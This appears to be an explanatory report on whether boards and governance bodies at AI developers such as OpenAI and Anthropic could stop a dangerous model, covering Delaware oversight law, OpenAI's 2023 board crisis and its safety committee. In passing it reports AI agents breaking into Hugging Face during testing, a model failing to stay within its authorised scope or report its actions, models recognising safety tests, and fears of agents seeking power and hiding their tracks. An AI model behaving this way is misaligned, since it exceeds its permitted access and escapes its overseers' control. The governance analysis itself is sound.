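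If no law forbids it, releasing a dangerous AI model looks much like a business decision too. No Delaware court has held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, although the judge in the SolarWinds case thought liability was conceivable in an extreme case. A board that knowingly risked millions of lives might be such a case, but the court would have to make new law to hold the directors liable.

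Claims that meet these requirements can be expensive. Directors of Cencora, a drug distributor accused of ignoring suspicious opioid orders, settled for $111 million. But a company can move to a state that gives directors more protection. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas. Bloomberg Law reports that the Texas statute presumes directors acted in good faith and requires claimants to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

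### A board that watched the problem and carried on

Boeing's shareholders sued again after a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel's four bolts for a repair and never put them back. In August 2026, Zurn dismissed the new suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, and her reasons are the best guide to how a Delaware court might treat an AI company's board.

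By then Boeing had the system it had lacked before the crashes. The board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from reports the directors had received. Zurn found many of these warnings described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others had nothing to do with the missing bolts, and a warning counts only if it is similar enough to the disaster that follows.

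One warning in the case is harder to dismiss. Workers had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and managers told the board in 2023 that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn still didn't consider this a red flag, because managers were investigating the causes, retraining staff and trying new tools. In her view, a report on a risk that people were working to reduce did not put the directors on notice that they had to step in.

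Zurn worried that the shareholders' argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. The concern is sensible, since directors who could be sued over every warning they received would prefer to receive fewer. But the ruling lets a board satisfy the oversight duty while a known problem goes unsolved for years. An AI developer's board would be in much the same position as Boeing's if it heard every quarter that models can still recognise safety tests and that researchers are still working on the problem.

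Investors have so far done better with claims that Boeing misled them. In 2024, a federal court allowed a securities suit over the same accident to proceed. Anthropic's frankness in its S-1 may therefore protect its directors from a more promising kind of lawsuit, even if it gives shareholders material for an oversight claim.

### Does a warning to investors put the board on notice?

Bad faith requires knowledge, which claimants usually find hardest to prove, but shareholders could argue that the S-1 proves it. The directors who signed the filing can hardly deny knowing what it says, whereas Blue Bell's directors could at least say that nobody had told them about the listeria. Stanford Law School argues that the strongest case for bad faith would involve directors who learned that a design would gradually make a system impossible to monitor and went ahead without demanding adequate controls.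 Anthropic's warning that autonomous work may move too fast for human reviewers comes fairly close to describing such a system.

The companies' hacking incidents would support this argument better than their warnings about extinction would. If another break-in did great damage a year later, shareholders could point to a specific earlier event of the same kind, as Boeing's shareholders did with the first crash.

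The directors' lawyers would reply that disclosing a general risk does not make it a red flag. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors cover risks ranging from competition to human extinction, and the 95 pages of warnings in the second Boeing case weren't enough. A filing that describes a danger also suggests that the company was watching for it. If the board received regular reports, questioned managers, paid for research into the problem and kept good minutes, a court would presume that it had acted in good faith, even if the company's model later caused a disaster.

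On the present case law, the directors have the better argument. The duty would require little of the invented company's directors. Suppose they discuss the disabled logs on Monday, ask managers to watch the model closely, record their reasons and let the launch go ahead on Tuesday. The decision may be terrible, but it is informed, so a shareholder would struggle to show bad faith. The directors would face more legal risk if they had heard about the test and avoided discussing it.

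A board can't protect itself with a committee that exists only on paper. In 2020 the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against directors of Kandi Technologies, a maker of parts for electric vehicles, whose audit committee had received years of warnings about the company's accounts without acting on them. Stanford Law School interprets the ruling as a refusal to accept the appearance of oversight as a defence.

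The position changes if the release would break the law, because Delaware directors may not knowingly make a company break the law to earn more, however small the penalty. The Court of Chancery applied this principle in 2011 to Massey Energy, a coal company whose board had let a domineering chief executive flout mine-safety rules. California's fine for breaking a published safety framework would hardly deter the hypothetical developer, but if its framework clearly barred the release and the directors knowingly approved it, they could face a claim for disloyalty. The risk of such a claim is much lower if the framework is vague, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep it that way.

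Legal writers disagree about how far courts will extend the board's oversight duty to AI. Stanford Law School says the safety of self-improving AI could plausibly count as a "mission critical" risk, but admits that no court has said so and that Delaware's judges have been slow to extend the idea to software. Akin Gump is more worried for directors, because AI has no equivalent of the detailed audit committee rules that a board can use to judge whether it has done enough. The lack of rules may also help directors, since it makes a breach harder for a claimant to prove. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation in Hamburg in July, treats corporate law as the main law that already governs AI companies, yet concludes that the oversight duty "requires attention without specifying conclusions".

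The easiest target for a lawsuit may be an ordinary company that uses AI with little thought. Stanford Law School suggests that a logistics firm whose software rewrites its own code overnight could make a clearer test case than a frontier laboratory. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites a 2026 survey in which only 26% of directors said their boards discussed AI at every meeting. A frontier developer is likely to have far more evidence that its directors paid attention.

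The law also protects a board that chooses to be careful. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld a decision by the directors of Market Basket, a supermarket chain, to dismiss a very successful chief executive who had resisted their oversight. Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal* stresses the court's view that directors may act on credible risks before any harm occurs. By the same reasoning, the invented company's directors could postpone Tuesday's launch and would probably win any lawsuit over it, even if the delay lost the company a great deal of money.

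### What public benefit status adds

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company may protect the public only if they can connect doing so to shareholders' long-term interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more freedom. They could reject a profitable release because it would endanger other people, without having to claim that caution would eventually benefit shareholders.

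The statute does little to make directors use this freedom. They meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could probably justify either releasing a risky model or holding it back. Even if a court found that directors had failed in this duty, they would not normally owe damages unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter made them liable. A claimant might still persuade the court to block the decision.

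Only shareholders can ask a court to enforce the balance, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If its shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough, even if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a campaign group could reach the threshold if 2,000 supporters put in $1,000 each. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so suing required the full 2%. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which means 2% would have cost around $10 billion.

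People who don't own shares can't enforce the duty, even though the directors must consider their interests. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's public purpose would benefit them. If everyone whom AI might affect could sue, almost anyone on earth could challenge any release, whether they wanted a new medicine sooner or feared an epidemic. But the rule leaves enforcement to investors, who gain from the release and may be the least likely to object.

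People injured by an AI product can sue the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, its chief executive and a director. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT in a way that encouraged emotional dependence and that, to launch before a competitor, it overrode its safety team's request for more testing time. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* compares these allegations to the ignored warnings in *Marchand* and links the claims against individuals to the McDonald's ruling. The comparison is limited because the Raines are suing over their son's death, not over a breach of a duty that Altman owed to OpenAI.

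Such cases could still strengthen the oversight duty indirectly. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a teenage user and awarded about $6 million in all. The Hamburg presentation argues that once a jury has found a product unreasonably dangerous, directors can no longer treat its safety as an ordinary business risk. That is plausible for harms that courts see repeatedly, but a developer may not face a trial over a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe has happened.

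Shareholders have already sued the directors of Meta, a large AI developer, though not over AI. The claims concerned the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, and Meta's leaders settled them for $190 million, on the second day of the trial according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*. Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI concerns the company's founding promises as a charity. Stanford Law School wrote in March 2026 that nobody had yet brought an oversight claim over self-improving AI.

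## What happened when OpenAI's board used its power, and what replaced it?

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more legal freedom to put safety before profit than almost any other company's. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money but kept the nonprofit's board in control. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a board seat. No investor could vote the directors out. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were set to leave the board.

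### Five days in November

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The outside directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the three outside directors had come to distrust Altman. DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety committee had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner has said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

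Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents for the other directors. One of his memos began with the word "Lying", according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. He was so afraid of Altman that he sent the material as disappearing messages, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

The four directors voted on 16 November. At noon the next day, a Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman then resigned from the company. In public the directors said little more than that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work.

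Microsoft heard the news only at the last minute. Altman went home, set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" and spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone. When the directors pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, people listening recall him saying he couldn't change his personality.

On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for all employees. Late on Tuesday the directors gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Bret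 Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened, but OpenAI published only a short summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, trust had broken down, Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Techzine reports that six people involved in the inquiry told the New Yorker it seemed designed to limit transparency.

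### Why legal power failed

The board passed two of the four tests of a check fairly well. It had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and its outside directors held no shares in OpenAI. It did worse at learning of the danger, because Altman was both the person it oversaw and its main source of information. The directors got what information they had from Toner's own checking and from Sutskever and Murati, who decided to talk.

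The directors also had no rule, set in advance, for when a chief executive must leave. If OpenAI's policies had required the removal of a chief executive who misreported a safety committee's decision, the directors could have told employees that Altman had reported three approvals when there was one. Instead, they had to defend a general judgement about his honesty to people who mostly liked him and had seen none of the evidence.

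Even a clear rule might not have saved the directors, because their legal power did not extend to the people and computers that made OpenAI valuable. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, so a collapse would have cost many of them a fortune. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had a licence to the technology. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same researchers built similar models at Microsoft, whose board owed no duty to humanity. A director who cared only about safety might therefore also have given in, much as a developer in a race may decide that holding back is useless if its rivals won't.

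Roberto Tallarita, a governance scholar at Harvard, concluded that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive and that only governments can handle catastrophic AI risk, Board Agenda reported in December 2023. He thought independence was not enough to make directors pursue a social goal, and that they might also need outside scrutiny of their decisions. OpenAI's directors made such scrutiny almost impossible by not disclosing their reasons.

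### Was the dismissal about safety?

A more modest reading is that the board explained itself badly. According to an internal memo, the decision was not a response to malfeasance. After asking the directors for their reasons, Shear wrote that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", WIRED reported in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. If the directors had published Sutskever's evidence on the Friday, some of the staff might have backed them or at least waited. On this reading, the episode shows that a board needs to explain why it is firing a popular chief executive, but it is little evidence of whether a board could stop a dangerous model.

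Toner's account partly supports this. She said in 2024 that after years of such behaviour, all four directors had concluded that they couldn't believe what Altman told them (Fortune, 2024). She also said that after the publication of a paper she had co-written, which rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. None of this concerned a particular model that the directors wanted to stop.

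But a board that relies on its chief executive to report test results can't oversee safety if he misleads it. The GPT-4 approvals were a safety matter, and Murati made a similar allegation from inside the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony in a deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering his evidence, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). When a lawyer confronted Altman with accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it. They testified in a case brought by Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, but that doesn't make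 their sworn evidence less credible.

The episode is therefore good evidence that legal control may not be enough to remove a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep. It is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a release, because employees who would resign over the loss of their leader might accept a two-month delay to a model, particularly if they could read the test results. Toner and McCauley drew the broader conclusion that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance could not protect the public without regulation, in a 2024 article for the Economist covered in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024).

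### The terms of October 2025

Investors wanted OpenAI to become a more conventional company. According to The Conversation, the $6.6 billion they invested in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan after talks with Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities' assets. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would stay in charge and become a large shareholder. Both attorneys general then agreed not to object.

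Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new public benefit corporation through a special class of shares. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Other investors own about three quarters of the company but can't choose its board. The Foundation keeps this control only as long as it holds the special shares, but nobody can force it to give them up.

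On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than ordinary public benefit status, which lets directors weigh profit against the public good. But it does not require them to put safety first, because the mission is to benefit humanity and a director may sincerely think that an early release would do so. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have argued that the future is safer if many people have access to powerful AI. Directors who agree could approve a risky model without considering profit.

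The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. It therefore has more discretion than a committee that only checks whether managers followed a written policy. But no term requires it to stop any particular model, so its effectiveness as a check depends heavily on who its members are.

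Altman was one of the four directors who led the committee when OpenAI's board set it up in May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. He had left it by September. The Verge's Peters reported that Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon, now chaired the committee, whose members included D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and lawyer Nicole Seligman. Kolter has said that the committee's work covers risks to chatbot users' mental health as well as weapons of mass destruction, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Under the 2025 terms, the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

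Nearly all the other Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so a director might approve a launch at the company and then oversee that approval at the Foundation. The memorandum required the Foundation to have, within a year, one more director besides the committee's chair who served only on its own board. It also required the rest to take annual training in directors' duties, which seems a mild remedy for the conflict.

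The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Its holding was worth $130 billion at the restructuring and is now worth close to $200 billion. If stopping a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, or ten years of grants at its stated minimum of $1 billion a year. The mission-only rule forbids directors to consider such a loss, but it would be hard to prove in court that they had.

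In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. Critics in the same story saw many ways for the company to end up in charge anyway, and a former OpenAI employee said the committee needed more independence to work well.

### What the committee has done

Most of what outsiders know about the committee's decisions comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its demands for more information before a final review had delayed others many times, and that the company hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), written by lawyers at two organisations that campaign on AI safety, reviews the 2025 agreements term by term. It quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes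 that OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee used its powers.

The testimony shows that the committee is more than symbolic. The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's managers respect its judgement, or that it has so far asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. It would help to know whether either request postponed a major launch, and for how long.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The committee could have stopped the release and evidently did not. Its reasons matter more than usual because, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's written safety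 framework did not yet specify the safeguards that a model at that level needed. The committee therefore had no fixed standard for judging the new protections OpenAI had developed.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It isn't clear whether the committee ordered this, prompted it by asking questions or heard about it afterwards. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a decision that seemed unilateral, but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. If managers did act alone, the decision reflects well on them but doesn't show whether anyone could have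 stopped them if they had wanted to release the model.

The attack on Hugging Face raises a more basic doubt about whether the committee hears of problems in time. OpenAI's agents began using an improvised message board in May 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had disclosed it, OpenAI realised that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but this would be more reassuring if outsiders knew that the committee had been kept informed before the attack.

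A veto on releases could not have prevented that attack, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. The committee's remit also covers development, but to act on it, its part-time members would have to hear about unusual activity within days, from staff who didn't think it serious enough to stop a test. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

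OpenAI could answer some of these questions by publishing existing documents, such as the contract that sets out the committee's approval right and the Foundation board's September 2024 resolution defining the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain also calls for OpenAI to explain how it interprets "safety and security", since a narrow definition would let managers take many risky decisions without the committee's approval. Some details would help hackers, but a list of any models the committee has delayed, with dates and brief reasons, probably wouldn't.

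### A director who thinks the risk is too high

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level".

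The risk Christiano means is a permanent loss of control over AI. He thinks AI systems might be able to do all AI research within anywhere from several months to several years. Better systems would then build still better ones, perhaps making more algorithmic progress in six months than researchers have made in nearly a decade. Developers train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, which he fears could lead the agents to seek power and hide their tracks. He considers the recent incidents evidence that this danger is not just theoretical. If developers build superintelligent systems without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of them permanently, in which case most people could die.

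He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stresses that these are subjective beliefs. Not every loss of control would kill everyone, but even if only a quarter did, the resulting 1% risk over the next year would far exceed the British limit on risks to the public.

Despite these beliefs, Christiano agreed to help oversee OpenAI because, he says, it could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion" by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence. His appointment adds expertise to the committee and gives it a second member with no seat on the company's board. It doesn't add to the committee's powers, and he joins four existing members. If they overruled him on a dangerous model, he could resign, and outsiders would probably learn more from his reasons for leaving than they have from the committee so far.

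Christiano also wrote that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee is not evidence that OpenAI is safe.

### Verdicts a year later

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics for the agreement's first anniversary, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The report probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits. Its writers say they wrote to Bonta in May 2026, and a press release from the Economic Security Project describes a letter in which the coalition asked him to examine the same conflicts of interest.

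Their most serious evidence concerns financial ties. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all hold shares. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition had already asked Bonta to investigate that deal. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. D'Angelo was on the safety committee in 2024, and halting a major model could reduce OpenAI's need for chips. This falls well short of showing that he would vote to protect his investment, but a truly independent check should avoid this kind of interest.

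The report card is less fair on some other points. It calls Christiano's appointment a last-minute step, although it came about six weeks before the deadline. It also accuses OpenAI of dismantling safety teams since the restructuring, but OpenAI dissolved the first team on the list in May 2024, before the restructuring. The critics are campaigners, and their report card is more useful for its facts than for its grades.

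Bonta, who had promised to keep a close eye on OpenAI, went further than the critics and sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office also said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The 2025 terms entitle his office to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior managers, so if his office is right, even an official with special access can't find out what happened.

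OpenAI disputes this account. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has also said it restarted its largest paused training run only after new safety requirements were in place. These steps are real, and some were expensive, but managers took most of them after an attack, while the 2025 terms were meant to give a separate body the power to act before one.

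Toner's assessment falls between those of OpenAI and its harshest critics. In September she called the delay to OpenAI's latest model a good decision, but said that the leading developers are in a race and that none has a settled science of safety to rely on, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). In November she said she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, so she wants different structures and more people involved in the decisions.

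The safety committee has one advantage over the board Toner served on, because it can postpone a single model, which gives employees far less reason to revolt than the loss of their chief executive. But employees could still resign, and investors could still withhold money, if the committee blocked OpenAI's most important product shortly before the company went public.

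## Could Anthropic's trust, or any other lab's board, stop the company?

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and designed a different governance structure before OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Anthropic has a fairly ordinary board, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), chooses most of the directors. While OpenAI's staff were threatening to resign, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He was probably right, but mainly because the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, which also makes it harder for the trust to stop anything.

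### Who holds which votes

Anthropic has five classes of share. The trust holds the only Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold the only Class F share through a company, Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9%. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, and Anthropic tells investors that these vote "only on certain limited matters".

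Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A founder who gives away nearly all of their own shares still has a say. The arrangement has no expiry date. It ends only if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days, and even then the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares only after a 450-day transition (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

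Founder control was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's seven drafts of the S-1 and reports that the first confidential draft had no founder share and left control with the trust. The terms then stayed the same through the share sale. Financial Express found the same voting rights in the amended prospectus, and The Tech Portal reported them again when trading began on 19 November. Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million, but this didn't affect control because new shares can't dilute the founders' 50.1%.

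### If the trustees wanted to delay a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. The trustees decide it is too dangerous and want a three-month delay, but all seven founders want to go ahead.

Anthropic's trustees can't order a model's release delayed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model directly, but Anthropic's trust acts only through the directors it elects. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit found no such power in the company's prospectus either.

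The trustees would begin by calling their four directors. If all four agreed, they could outvote the other three and instruct Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to delay the release. If he refused, he would risk dismissal by the board. This could take only a few days, and it is the trust's best chance of stopping the release.

But the trustees would need all four of the trust's directors to vote together. Dario and Daniela Amodei, both founders, hold two of the other seats, and the founders' votes elect the remaining director, so the founders could have a majority if even one of the trust's directors sided with them. The trust's directors owe their duties to the company, not to the trust, and one of them might honestly think the model safe enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, also describes one of the trust's four seats as "trickier" than the others.

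If a director refused, the trustees could replace him. Delaware law lets shareholders act by signing a document instead of holding a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it, so the removal might take a day. Removing him without a replacement would leave the board tied three to three. To break the tie, the trustees would need someone qualified who was willing to join the board of a $1.5 trillion company during a dispute, and finding that person could take weeks. Meanwhile, the founders would still be running the company and could release the model on schedule.

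This assumes that the trustees learn of the danger in time. Anthropic reportedly gives them regular safety briefings, and they can ask for an outside review of its risk reports. That is more than many boards get, but the briefings come from the managers whose decision the trustees would be questioning. Those managers could themselves have been misled by a model that recognised when it was being tested.

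### How the founders could answer

The trust's designers deliberately let a large enough majority of shareholders overrule the trustees by changing the trust's terms without their consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they called this a "failsafe" for investors and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

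Critics thought this might defeat the purpose of the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the company's charter and concluded that shareholders' power over the trust probably lay mostly in a separate, unpublished agreement. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described a supermajority of investors as able to terminate the trust.

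The share sale appears to have moved the power to overrule the trust from outside investors to people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. He adds that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The change protects the trust from Amazon, Google or an impatient hedge fund, but not from the founders, who are its opponents in the imagined dispute.

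At OpenAI, employees reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they would also have votes. Those with the most votes would be people who had promised to give away the most, and some of them may have joined because they were worried about AI, so they might well side with the trustees. But a delay that lowered the share price would also reduce the value of their promised gifts.

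A shareholder vote would take time, because Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a meeting and a public company must first prepare formal papers for its shareholders. The founders therefore probably couldn't overrule the trust before the planned release. But if the trust's directors failed to agree within two weeks, the release would go ahead as the founders had planned. The trust is most likely to succeed if, long before any dispute, it has chosen four directors who share its view of the risk.

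### Who the trustees and directors are

CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The company has some say, then, over who is meant to check it. Turnover has also been high. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left in January 2026, when Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. By October, Cuéllar was no longer a trustee either.

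Lichtenberg lists the four remaining trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty, so the trustees could split two against two. They are an impressive group, but none of them became known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair.

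The trustees hold no shares, which makes them more independent than most directors, but a high share price could still benefit them. Anthropic has put about 847 million shares, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, and the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or roughly $113 billion. Charities could receive much of this money, so a trustee who runs one might have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success, though a much weaker one than the founders have. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* puts each founder's stake at about $20 billion, so a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them $2 billion, or $400 million after allowing for the pledge.

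In late 2023, the trust elected only one of Anthropic's five directors. Anthropic announced that the trust reached a board majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's president praised his experience of developing medicines under close regulation, in an industry where a regulator must approve a product before anyone can sell it.

Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Two people can follow the subject more closely than a full board, although Narasimhan also runs a very large company. Unlike OpenAI's committee, theirs has no known right to block a release, so they would have to persuade at least two more directors to block one.

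Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules. Anthropic uses the exemption to include Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee, which independent directors would otherwise run. Its audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors. The exemption matters less than it would at other companies because the trust makes the final choice for four seats, but it gives management a formal role in choosing the directors who oversee it.

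The trust is not known to have publicly opposed Anthropic's managers over any model. That may reflect agreement, private influence or reluctance to use its power. A court case revealed that OpenAI's committee had twice asked for delays, so public silence alone doesn't show that a body is passive. But people outside Anthropic can't credit the trust with decisions they haven't seen it make. In NDTV's opinion piece, the columnist worries more about the founders, a close-knit group who share a belief in the company's special role and may be slow to tell one another that they are wrong. Former employees told the columnist that the company's view of existential risk was hard to contradict.

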